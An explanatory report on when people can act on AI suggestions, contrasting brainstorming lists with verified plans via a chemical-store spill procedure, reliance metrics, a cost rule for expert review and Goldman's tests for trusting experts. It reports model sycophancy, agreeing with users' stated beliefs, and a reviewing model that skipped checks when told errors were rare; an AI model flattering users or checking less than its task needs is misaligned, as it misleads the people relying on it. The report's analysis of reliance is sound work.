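# Relying on AI suggestions for ideas and for plans, and what expert review can catch

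## What it means to rely on a model's suggestion

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to what people type. In this report, "model" also covers the chatbots and software agents built on these programs. People ask models for ideas and for plans. A person relies on a model's suggestion when it determines what they do. The harm a wrong suggestion can do depends heavily on what the person asked for.

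The manager of a small chemical store might ask a model to "list ways this chemical store could go wrong". The model returns thirty items, including a leaking drum, acid shelved above bleach, a blocked vent, and a few that make no sense for the building. The manager crosses out those few and looks into the rest, so a bad item takes only a minute to dismiss. If the manager instead asks the model to "write the safety procedure for this chemical store", the reply may draw on much the same knowledge, but it comes as numbered steps to follow rather than ideas to assess. A worker dealing with a spill will carry out step four without questioning it. If that step is to hose down a substance that reacts with water, no one will catch the error before it causes harm.

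Asking for the list is *brainstorming use*, which means asking a model for candidate ideas that someone will judge one by one before anyone acts on them. The store needs a *verified plan* on its wall, which is a set of steps that people will act on and that someone has checked against evidence, rules or tests that do not depend on the model. The model's procedure is only a draft until someone has checked it this way. Asking the same model whether the draft is sound does not verify it, since one gap in the model's knowledge can produce both the mistake and the approval. *Expert review* means that a person qualified in the field checks the output before use and can change or reject it.

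Someone can ask a model for ideas and later use the same text as part of a plan. If the manager files the thirty items as the store's complete list of hazards and buys equipment only for those, a missing item becomes dangerous.

An *error of commission* is something false in the output, like the water in step four. An *error of omission* is something necessary that is missing from it, such as clearing the building first. (Research on automation also uses these terms for the operator's own mistakes of acting on a false signal or failing to act because no signal came.) *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) counted the two separately in eight models' advice. In the work-up, the investigations that come before treatment, the rate of omitted decisions was 33.4% and the rate of wrong ones was 0.3%. In staging, which establishes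 how far a cancer has spread, the rates were 3.1% and 48.2%. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of clinical answers from six models, also scored harm from commission and omission separately. Average harm from commission was below 0.5 for four of the models, and average harm from omission was at least 0.79 for all six.

A reviewer who checks only the sentences on the page would therefore have approved most of the faulty work-up advice. The *detection rate* is the share of existing errors that a reviewer finds, and it can be low for omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites earlier work in which physicians reviewed clinical notes without the source document and caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions that researchers had planted.

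### Trust and reliance

Relying on a model's suggestion means acting on it, whereas trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option, or who trusts the adviser in general but turns down one recommendation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that participants rated model advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but the final donation decisions of people advised by a model were no different from those of people who had human advice or none. Trust ratings are therefore weak evidence of what people do with a suggestion.

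*Appropriate reliance* means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Underreliance* is rejecting or ignoring advice that is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-part definition of *overreliance*: adopting an output that is wrong, or delegating to a system when such delegation is undesirable. Its example of the first part is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole, despite having the knowledge to act differently. Under the second part, a manager who lets a model decide whether the store may take in a new chemical can overrely even when the answer is right, if that decision belonged to an accountable person.

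Ibrahim and colleagues also stress that overreliance is usually unintentional. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. A manager shows automation bias if they have the data sheet in which the supplier forbids water but still leave step four unchanged. A manager who never had the sheet, or had no time to read it, has overrelied for a different reason.

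These ideas are older than language models. In a 1997 paper on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance and "disuse" to mean neglecting a system that would have helped. They attributed much disuse to false alarms. Both failures can also occur with language models.

### Two rates, and what average accuracy hides

Most experiments on reliance use a procedure from the study of human advice. A person answers a question alone, sees the adviser's answer, and then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues use these data to calculate two rates: relative AI reliance (RAIR), which is how often people adopt correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR), which is how often they resist wrong advice.

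RAIR = (cases in which the person was wrong, the model was right, and the person switched to the model's answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was wrong and the model was right)

RSR = (cases in which the person was right, the model was wrong, and the person kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases in which the person was right and the model was wrong)

Both measures range from 0 to 1. They exclude cases where the person and the model agree from the start, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgement.

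An invented example illustrates the rates. An inspector answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether two chemicals may share a shelf and then sees a model's answers.

| Before the advice | Cases | What the inspector does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps the answer | 50 |
| Inspector wrong, model right | 30 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Inspector right, model wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer in 4 | 4 |
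| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps the answer | 0 |

RAIR is 18/30, or 0.6, and RSR is 4/10, or 0.4. The inspector's accuracy rose from 60% to 72%, although the inspector was as likely to switch when the model was wrong as when it was right, doing so in 60% of disagreements either way. Switching at random at the same rate would have produced the same gain on average, because the model was right in 30 disagreements and the inspector in only 10. An inspector who copied every answer would score 80%, with an RSR of zero. In general, if only the model is right in *a* cases and only the person in *b*, the number of right answers changes by *a* × RAIR − *b* × (1 − RSR). As models improve, *a* grows relative to *b*, and poor resistance to wrong advice reduces average accuracy less.

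That may be acceptable for brainstorming, but the average is the wrong measure for a safety procedure, because one of the six right answers the inspector abandoned could be the one about the acid and the bleach.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an experiment where 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. This extra display raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Because three quarters of the advice was right, accuracy rose by about two percentage points overall, too little to distinguish from chance in this experiment. The drop in overriding wrong advice was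 statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues use a term from earlier work, "blind-adherence paradox", for gains that come from following a mostly right system more often without telling its good advice from its bad.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance fails to separate how often a person follows advice from how well the person chooses when to follow it. The definition can also lead to contradictory conclusions. A team that does worse than the AI alone seems to follow the AI too little, but most of the team's loss may come from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and compare it with the level an ideal judge would choose given the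 same information.

The inspector sides with the model in 24 of 40 disagreements, a level of 60%. An ideal judge with enough information to settle every disagreement would side with the model in 30 of the 40 and score 90%. If that judge were limited to siding with the model 24 times, they would choose 24 of those 30 and score 84%. So of the 18 points between the inspector and the ideal, 6 come from following the model too seldom and 12 from following it on the wrong occasions. Urging the inspector to trust the model either more or less does not address those 12 points, but a way to tell which answers are wrong would help.

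Researchers also disagree about whether to judge reliance by its outcome. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, discusses a case from Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). A person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of an answer and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but this time the AI is wrong. The person overrelied if judged by outcome, but acted sensibly if judged by strategy. Strategy seems the better guide to conduct, because nobody can choose outcomes in advance. But judging by strategy requires a trustworthy figure for the model's accuracy on the task at hand, which a manager with a newly written spill procedure seldom has.

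Researchers have not settled on one measure of reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten judged reliance by whether the final decision was right, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' measures, RAIR and RSR, and two used a third scheme. The choice affects the results because the measures treat some cases differently. If the person and the adviser are both wrong and the answer doesn't change, the older approach of judging the final decision counts the case as overreliance, while RAIR and RSR exclude it.

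None of these measures fits a written plan very well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the measures assume a single answer, right or wrong, which the person accepts or rejects. A user of a language model may accept fourteen steps of a procedure and rewrite the fifteenth, after a conversation that has already shaped how the user sees the problem. They propose checking whether the user achieved the intended result, which is hard to do for a procedure meant for rare accidents.

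### Why a model's errors are hard to see

Bad writing usually gives readers some warning that a document may be unreliable. With a model's output they lose most of that warning, because models write fabricated facts in the same fluent, assured prose as true ones. Passi and colleagues report that users often treat a reply's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues trace part of the problem to training, in which human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct.

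Errors are also harder to notice when a model agrees with the user, because people lower their guard when they hear their own view. Models tend towards sycophancy, which means going along with what the user appears to believe. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* found that the model advisers were more sycophantic than the human ones, and that participants rated more sycophantic advisers, whether human or AI, as less manipulative. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less. Agreement between the sources of information a system uses has the same effect. In the car-price experiment, showing participants that the photographs and specifications agreed cut their overrides of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, although the system was no more accurate in those cases.

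People correct some of this with experience, provided they find out whether the advice was right. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were no more likely to be persuaded by right advice than by wrong advice, but they adjusted to the model's accuracy over a few rounds in which the researchers revealed the correct answers. People who rely on a model's suggestions for a spill procedure get no such feedback until there is a spill.

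By late 2026, however, models outperform many professionals on many tasks, so habitually rejecting their suggestions would be underreliance on a large scale. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave US medical licensing exam questions to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants answered 45.7% correctly alone and 57.5% after reading an analysis by one of eight models. The five larger models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 82% and 93% on their own, and newer models have since overtaken them. But a few participants dropped right answers after reading the analyses. One had correctly judged that a patient who reported good hearing was well, and changed the answer because the analysis mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss.

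The practical question is which outputs people can act on unchecked. It still matters as models improve because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, the remaining errors become harder to detect when the outputs around them are more convincing. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in industrial control rooms. She wrote that when a computer is installed because human judgement is not adequate, the person who must monitor it "has been given an impossible task". Those operators had to check decisions as the machine made them. The reviewer of a written safety procedure has more time, and can compare it with the suppliers' data sheets or run a drill, neither of which requires knowing more chemistry than the model.

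## When a suggestion needs checking: stakes, chance of error and cost of review

Comparing step four with the supplier's data sheet gives the same result whether a chemist, a trainee or a model wrote the step. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach introduced the standard terms for this distinction between where an idea comes from and whether it is any good. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he called the way a thinker arrives at an idea the *context of discovery* and the way the thinker defends it to others the *context of justification*. His example was a mathematician, who may find a theorem by one route and publish a proof that follows another. Richardson (2006), in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, interprets Reichenbach's justification as a public process in which people can check claims against the world and check one another.

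Earlier thinkers did not always separate how an idea was discovered from whether it was justified. Francis Bacon expected his method of tabulating observations to both produce new knowledge and secure it, so an idea's origin counted in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces a change in the 19th century, when judging a hypothesis by its consequences became more common. The view that an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone reached it spread with this change. Philosophers still disagree about where discovery ends and justification begins, but using AI for brainstorming requires only that a poor source can supply a good idea. People who reject an idea solely because of its source commit the genetic fallacy. An idea's history can be informative, but, as *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) explains, it need not settle whether the idea is true.

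This reasoning stops helping when people accept something because of its source. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates arguments, whose logic readers can judge without knowing who made them, from testimony, where facts about the speaker may matter. Step four of the spill procedure is testimony, since the worker cannot test it during a spill and follows it because the manager put it on the wall. Adding a reason, such as "This substance reacts with water, so use dry sand," would only partly help, because the worker would still have to trust someone's word that the substance reacts with water. The reliability of the source is therefore relevant when deciding whether to review a plan, because it affects the probability of error.

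### A rule for when review pays

Suppose a plan has a probability *p* of containing an error that would cause a loss *L*. If no one reviews the plan, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. A review costs *c*, and the reviewer finds and corrects a share *d* of such errors, which is the detection rate. The expected loss after review is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review pays when the loss it removes is larger than its cost:

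*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a spill procedure has a 2% chance of containing a harmful error, which would cause a loss of £100,000 if it took effect. A reviewer who charges £500 finds 60% of such errors. Without review, the expected loss is £2,000. The review reduces that by £1,200, for a net gain of £700, but leaves a 0.8% chance of a harmful error and an expected loss of £800. If the worst result were a wasted £50 box of absorbent, the same review would reduce the expected loss by only 60 pence and would not be worth the fee.

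With the other figures unchanged, the review costs more than it saves on average if the loss is below about £41,700, the chance of error is below about 0.83%, or the detection rate is below 25%. The detection rate matters for omissions, because physicians reading clinical notes without the source document caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and a £500 review with that detection rate would barely cover its cost.

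Factories have long used a similar rule. Baudin (2017) describes the "tipping point" that statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986 for incoming parts. A buyer inspects either every part or none, depending on how the share of defective parts compares with the relative cost of inspection. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a version for figures that software reads from financial documents. It uses the chance of error remaining after review instead of a detection rate, so it can account for reviewers who change a correct figure to a wrong one.

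The inputs to this calculation are hard to get. The chance of error has to be specific to the task at hand, and a model's general record can be a poor guide to it. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI in regulated firms, one open-weight model's accuracy averaged 0.927 across all the workflows tested but 0.319 on reconciliation, which means checking whether a statement's figures agree. A high score on a medical licensing exam is likewise weak evidence of how often a model makes mistakes about water-reactive chemicals.

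A wrong estimate of *p* also weakens the review. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, review 40 financial briefs drafted by another. Each brief had nine figures, and 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When the reviewing model was told the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs, and nine went out with a wrong figure. It corrected every error it had looked up evidence for, so the missed errors came entirely from checking less. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified helped little. The experiment does not show how people would behave, but a person told that a model is nearly always right has the same reason to skip the checking. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, a reviewer who thinks a source is ten times more reliable than it is can lose about five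 times as much as one who makes the opposite mistake.

It takes many audits to establish a good record. In the spill example, the break-even error rate was 0.83%. At that rate, a run of about 360 procedures would still be faultless by luck one time in twenty, so the manager would need roughly that many clean audits to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. (Dividing 3 by the tolerable rate gives a quick approximation.) This assumes that the audits catch every error. If they catch only 60%, the number rises to about 600. The procedures also have to be independent cases of the same kind of task, and the count may have to restart with a new version of the model. Few small businesses will ever have such a record, so the rest will have to guess *p*.

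The cost of review, *c*, rises with the reviewer's workload, because an hour spent on one draft delays everything else waiting for the same expert. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this and predicts that an overloaded reviewer will need to suspect a higher risk before opening a draft, so more drafts will go out unread. If a firm uses a model to write ten times as many procedures but still has only one safety officer, *c* rises for every procedure.

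### Good advice lost, and harm that cannot be undone

Reviewers sometimes reject sound advice, and the rule so far treats this as free. Let *f* be the share of sound plans that the reviewer wrongly rejects and *B* the value lost each time. Review then pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

If the reviewer in the spill example rejects 5% of sound procedures, and each wrongful rejection delays a delivery at a cost of £10,000, the extra cost is £490 and the net gain falls from £700 to £210. If the reviewer rejects 10%, the extra cost is £980 and the review does more harm than good. This cost of underreliance grows as models improve, because more of the output reaching the reviewer is right.

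Expected loss suits someone who makes the same sort of decision many times and can absorb each bad result. It works especially well for reversible choices. If the manager tries a new shelf layout and it proves awkward, the staff will complain within a week and the manager can move the shelves back, so *L* is small and the trial shows whether the layout works. Expected loss is less suitable when a mistake could cause an explosion, because the manager cannot undo the damage, and a low average loss across many stores does not help the owner of one that burned down.

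For such cases a limit on the remaining risk makes more sense than a price. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* has the person who owns the process set a maximum tolerable error rate for each critical item, and good performance elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it. Suppose the manager will accept at most a 0.1% chance of a lethal error. The reviewed procedure, at 0.8%, exceeds that limit even though the review was worth its fee. If reviewers' misses were unrelated, a second reviewer with the same detection rate would bring the figure down to 0.32%, and it would take four reviewers in total to get below 0.1%. But their misses are usually related. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a proposal for checking research produced by AI, makes the same point about software, warning that a claim will look clean if every tool misreads it in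 the same way. A drill, or a test on a small sample of the chemical, would probably add more than a fourth reviewer with the same training.

The rule also gives the wrong answer when one person pays for the review and another suffers the loss. Suppose the manager would bear only a tenth of the £100,000 and injured workers would bear the rest. The review would save the manager only £120, so the manager has no financial reason to spend £500 on it, even though it would save £1,200 across everyone affected. *L* therefore has to include other people's losses. Even then, the workers could reasonably object to weighing their injuries against a consultant's fee, which is another argument for a fixed limit.

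### Thirty ideas and twenty steps

Suppose each of the manager's thirty ideas has a 10% chance of being useful. The chance that all thirty are useless is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the list contains at least one useful idea about 96% of the time. Now suppose each of the twenty steps in the procedure has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that all twenty are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the procedure contains an error about a third of the time. The list is therefore more likely to contain a useful idea than the procedure is to be correct, even though each idea is much less reliable than each step.

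Expert review can still leave errors in the procedure. If the reviewer finds and corrects 60% of the wrong steps, each step is right 99.2% of the time, but the whole procedure is right only about 85% of the time. For the whole procedure to be right 99% of the time, each step would have to be right 99.95% of the time.

These figures assume that each item is right or wrong independently of the rest, which is doubtful when one model writes them all in one reply. A single wrong assumption about the building may make all thirty ideas fail. If all the items were right or wrong together, the chance of a useful idea would drop from 96% to 10%, and the chance of a faultless procedure would rise from 67% to 98%. Real cases lie somewhere in between. The expected number of wrong steps stays at 0.4 however the errors are related, so as faultless procedures become more likely, the procedures that do fail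 contain more errors on average.

Omissions also matter more in a plan than in a list of ideas. If the thirty ideas leave out the best one, the others are still as good, and the manager loses an opportunity but suffers no harm, provided nobody treats the list as complete. A procedure that leaves out clearing the building can injure someone even if all twenty written steps are correct. The 67% covers only the written steps. If there is a separate 10% chance that a necessary step is missing, the chance of a sound procedure falls to about 60%.

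Long lists take time to sort. That matters little at a minute per idea, but testing thirty ideas for experiments at a week each would occupy a laboratory for more than half a year. For such cases, Nie and Ye (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, try to filter out as many bad candidates as possible while capping the share of good ones wrongly rejected. Suppose one idea in ten is useful, and a filter removes 80% of the useless ideas and, by mistake, 10% of the useful ones. On average, about eight of the thirty remain for the laboratory to test, and the chance that at least one of them is useful is still 94%. Such a filter would be useless for a spill procedure, because it would remove a tenth of the necessary steps.

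### What a check costs

Some answers are hard to find but very easy to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives the example of a sudoku, which may take an hour to solve and a moment to check. A larger example came in July 2026, when mathematicians, with the help of the AI system Claude Fable, found a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed as a whole.

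In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification". A patient reader can confirm by hand that the map sends three different inputs to the same output, so it can't be reversed. A routine calculation then shows that a certain determinant equals −2 everywhere. Finding the map was harder. For that determinant to be constant, about 1,300 coefficients must all be zero, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has 120 free choices, and Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to succeed.

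Computers can also do this kind of checking. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in Isabelle/HOL, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. Their entry is dated July 20, the same day as the announcement. When a check takes this little effort and is this thorough, *c* is close to zero and *d* is close to one, so the reliability of the source hardly matters. A model that proposed ninety-nine false counterexamples for every true one would still be worth asking. A person still has to confirm that the statement in the program is the one mathematicians care about.

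Wei points out that some proposals take far longer to check than to make, whereas checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it improves people's health would take years. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of checking as dependent on how slowly feedback arrives, how experienced the checker is and what the checker's time is worth, with the cost rising steeply when feedback is slow. A chemical store's spill procedure, for example, gets its full test only when there is a spill. Checking is also expensive in research whose quality even specialists find hard to judge.

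Preparation can make review easier. Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of test cases for a program, which take work to create once but then make each new answer quick to check. The manager could spend a day going through the suppliers' data sheets and listing every substance that reacts with water. Anyone could then catch the error in step four in a minute, in this draft and in every later one. The list would not reveal that the procedure omits clearing the building, so an expert's time would be better spent looking for what is missing.

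### Matching the check to the risk

The chance of error and the effort of checking vary within a single piece of work, so checking every part equally is wasteful. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a course at Lehigh University that teaches students to vary how much they check. They check every reference that a general-purpose model generates from memory, because earlier work put the rate of invented bibliographic details at 30–50%. Errors are much rarer when a tool extracts data from a paper it has been given, so students check a 25% sample spread across the different kinds of item. The course also ranks uses of AI from least to most concerning, starting with explaining an unfamiliar term and ending with judging whether an idea is new without searching the literature.

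Checking a random sample of a tool's output is a good way to find out that the tool is unreliable, but a poor way to remove isolated errors. If four of 100 extracted figures are wrong, a random sample of 25 will miss all four about 31% of the time. If twenty are wrong, the sample will almost certainly include at least one. Sampling is therefore acceptable for a literature review in which one wrong figure changes little, but not for the doses in a treatment plan. In Gogovi's survey, students reported feeling more confident about spotting invented material, which does not measure how many errors they caught.

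*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* reserves human attention for a few decisions before and after a largely automatic run. A researcher first states the claims and what would count as confirming them. After the run, the researcher looks hardest at the claims on which the tools disagreed or reached no clear result. This saves much reading, but it depends on errors making the tools disagree.

Many recommendations can't be checked against a known correct answer. For these, *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a "reliance certificate", which records how well a model's preference between two options holds when the question changes. Suppose the manager asks whether to spend first on ventilation or on a second spill kit. Tier 0 repeats the question. Tier 1 rewords it without changing the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options. Tier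 2 asks about narrower cases, such as a store that holds only solvents, and Tier 3 asks about broader or neighbouring ones, such as a whole warehouse. The first tier at which the model's preference changes determines the category.

| First change of preference | Category | What the manager still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 or 1 | No Warrant | Whether there is any basis for the recommendation |
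| Tier 2 | Conditional Warrant | Which narrower case applies to this store |
| Tier 3 | Basic Warrant | Whether the decision will extend beyond this store |
| None | Strong Warrant | Whether the model is consistently wrong |

The last entry in the table goes further than Vardi and Sedoc, who describe Strong Warrant as meaning that reliance is broadly supported, but it follows from the limits they set out. They tested the certificate on 100 everyday choices without a checkable answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the seven models, was rated No Warrant on 25 of them, and the small Llama 3.1 8B on 81. The certificate also revealed weaknesses that were not apparent from the models' stated confidence. Two models reported 100% confidence about whether an artist does better to sell 100 tickets in a 100-seat venue or 750 in a 1,000-seat one, but neither kept to its answer when asked again.

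Failing the early tiers is a good reason to look closer, but passing all four is weaker evidence that a suggestion is sound, because the tests measure consistency rather than correctness. For six of the seven models, higher categories went with greater agreement among people who answered the same questions. In a separate set of 40 questions, the model chose the experts' preferred option whenever they had one and the certificate was above No Warrant. These results are encouraging, but the set of 40 was small, and people can agree on something false. A model that wrongly treated water as safe to use on a particular chemical could recommend it under every rewording and earn Strong Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might pass every test, and that a finite set of questions can miss the one case in which the advice would change.

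They therefore treat the certificate as one input to a decision, with more scrutiny when the stakes are high or the choice is hard to reverse. In the rule, a pass lowers *p* by an unknown amount. Their version also handles only choices between two options, so it could test the choice of sand over water in step four but not whether the procedure is complete.

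## How a language model differs from other unreliable sources

A manager who doubts a model's advice to hose down a spill can consult another source, such as a stranger at a trade fair, an online forum for warehouse staff, Wikipedia, a search engine or a consultant chemist. All of these can be wrong too, but people have long-standing habits for judging how much to trust them. The table applies the same seven tests to each source.

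| Test | Stranger | Forum | Wikipedia | Search engine | Consultant chemist | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track record in the field | Unknown | Old posts of regular members | Varies by article | Varies by page | Past clients | Test scores, seldom on the user's own task |
| Visible signs of competence | Manner | Votes and replies | Footnotes, warning banners | Publisher of each page | Qualifications | Fluent prose, right or wrong |
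| Independence of errors | One opinion | Partial: members repeat one another | Partial: editors share sources | Partial: pages copy one another | Fairly high for a second chemist who works separately | Low for repeated answers, partial for other models |
| Ability to give sources | Sometimes | Often | Policy requires them | Links to every page | Usually | Yes, but some are wrong or invented |
| Motive | Usually none | Status, sometimes sales | Interest in the topic, sometimes promotion | Advertising income | Fees and reputation | The developer wants users to return |
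| Accountability | None | Loss of standing | Blocked accounts | Little for what the pages say | Contract, professional body, courts | No named adviser |
| Public correction | None | Replies | Edits that anyone can see | Rival pages | Sometimes, by colleagues | None in a private chat |

The last row matters more than it may seem. If someone on a forum recommends using water on a chemical that reacts with it, another member may object, and later readers will see both posts. A model can give the same advice to a thousand managers in separate conversations, where none of them will see another's objection. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, recalls that critics once doubted whether anyone could judge a Wikipedia article without knowing its author. Wikipedia addressed some of those doubts with policies that made misinformation harder to insert. Developers also correct their models, but Magnus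 points out that users cannot tell whether a developer has fixed a general fault or only the one answer that drew complaints.

Search engines leave more of the judging to the reader than language models do. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts reading several result pages with getting one answer that a model has compiled from them. The single answer saves time, but it hides clues such as who published each page and whether the publisher sells a related product. Models that search the web can cite their sources, but a citation only helps readers who open it, because the paper notes that models may cite a page that merely repeats the original, attribute made-up content to a real page, or make up the source.

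A consultant chemist who gives bad advice can lose clients, a licence or a lawsuit, and so has a reason to admit ignorance. That risk is part of why a person's word is worth taking. Philosophers usually say that testimony deserves trust when the speaker is competent and sincere, but Magnus argues that sincerity does not apply to a chatbot, because it has no beliefs in the usual sense. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between an informant, whose word people treat as testimony, and a mere source of information, such as a thermometer. It notes that people treat models as informants on matters of fact. But the reasons for relying on a model are more like those for relying on a thermometer, because they come from testing it.

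In *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, Bennett distinguishes believing an expert from following an expert's recommendation, and argues that following one raises further problems. The manager may rightly believe a model's claim that a chemical reacts with water, and still not know whether the procedure it recommends suits the store's drains, exits and staff. A consultant can inspect the building, but a model depends largely on what the manager thought to mention.

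### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals by people who know the field, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

**Arguments.** Novices usually cannot judge an expert's technical premises. They may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign, but warns against giving much weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them. Answering every objection is a weaker sign of knowledge in a language model, because it can rebut almost any objection in seconds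 and will often argue the opposite case just as fluently on request.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) scored written answers from 15 models on how directly they addressed the question and how well they matched an expert's answer. Models that scored higher on directness tended to score lower on correctness, with a rank correlation of −0.46. Qwen 2.5 72B came first for directness and fourth from last for correctness. Fifteen models are too few to establish that correctness falls as directness rises, but the result does not support judging an answer by how responsive it sounds. Arguments are still useful when the user can check the premises. For example, "The data sheet forbids water" is a good reason because the manager can open the data sheet and check.

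A language model's nearest equivalents to credentials are exam scores and leaderboard rankings. A person who passes a chemistry exam can usually do related things that the exam did not cover, but this is less safe to assume of a model. On 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 90.5% of the time, but its written answers to other questions scored only 0.447 out of 1 for correctness. That score measures agreement with a reference answer, so it does not mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. None of the models tested had web access, and about half of the legal provisions they cited were right. The models ranked nearly the same in both formats, with a correlation of 0.94, so exam scores are a good way to choose between models, but they are a poor guide to how far to trust the one chosen.

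**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A model has an advantage over a salesperson because it earns no commission on spill kits. But it tends to agree with the user, which is a different kind of bias, and the user can trigger it by accident. It is better to ask a model "What should I use on this?" than "Water is fine for this, isn't it?"

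Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get, because outsiders can often check an expert's claim after the event. Few people in 2000 could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A model's track record is easier to assess than that of almost any human source. The manager could ask the model fifty questions whose answers are on the data sheets, which few consultants would agree to, and everyone who uses the same version can use the results of one published test.

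Magnus doubts that a general reliability figure for chatbots would mean much, because providers keep changing them and the answers vary with topic and wording. Testing a person on topics the questioner knows works because an expert's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the questioner's does. ChatGPT 3.5, however, gave Magnus fairly good answers about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then terrible ones about a closely related but obscure thesis. When he had asked about the thesis first, it had replied that it had no information. The manager's fifty questions should therefore cover the same kind of chemical and the same kind of decision, in the wording that staff will use. Even fifty correct answers would show only that the error rate is probably below about 6%.

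### Why ten answers are not ten witnesses

Agreement, the remaining item on Goldman's list, is the easiest to misread. A manager might ask one model the same question ten times and take comfort in ten matching answers. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to work out what such agreement is worth. Let *H* be the claim that a substance reacts with water, and suppose that sources *X* and *Y* both assert it. The first assertion multiplies the odds in favour of *H* by

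P(*X* asserts *H*, if *H* is true) ÷ P(*X* asserts *H*, if *H* is false)

The second multiplies them again by

P(*Y* asserts *H*, if *X* does and *H* is true) ÷ P(*Y* asserts *H*, if *X* does and *H* is false)

If a second source is just as likely to repeat the first source's claim when the claim is false as when it is true, its agreement adds no evidence, however reliable the first source may be. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". An extreme example is a guru's follower who believes whatever the guru believes.

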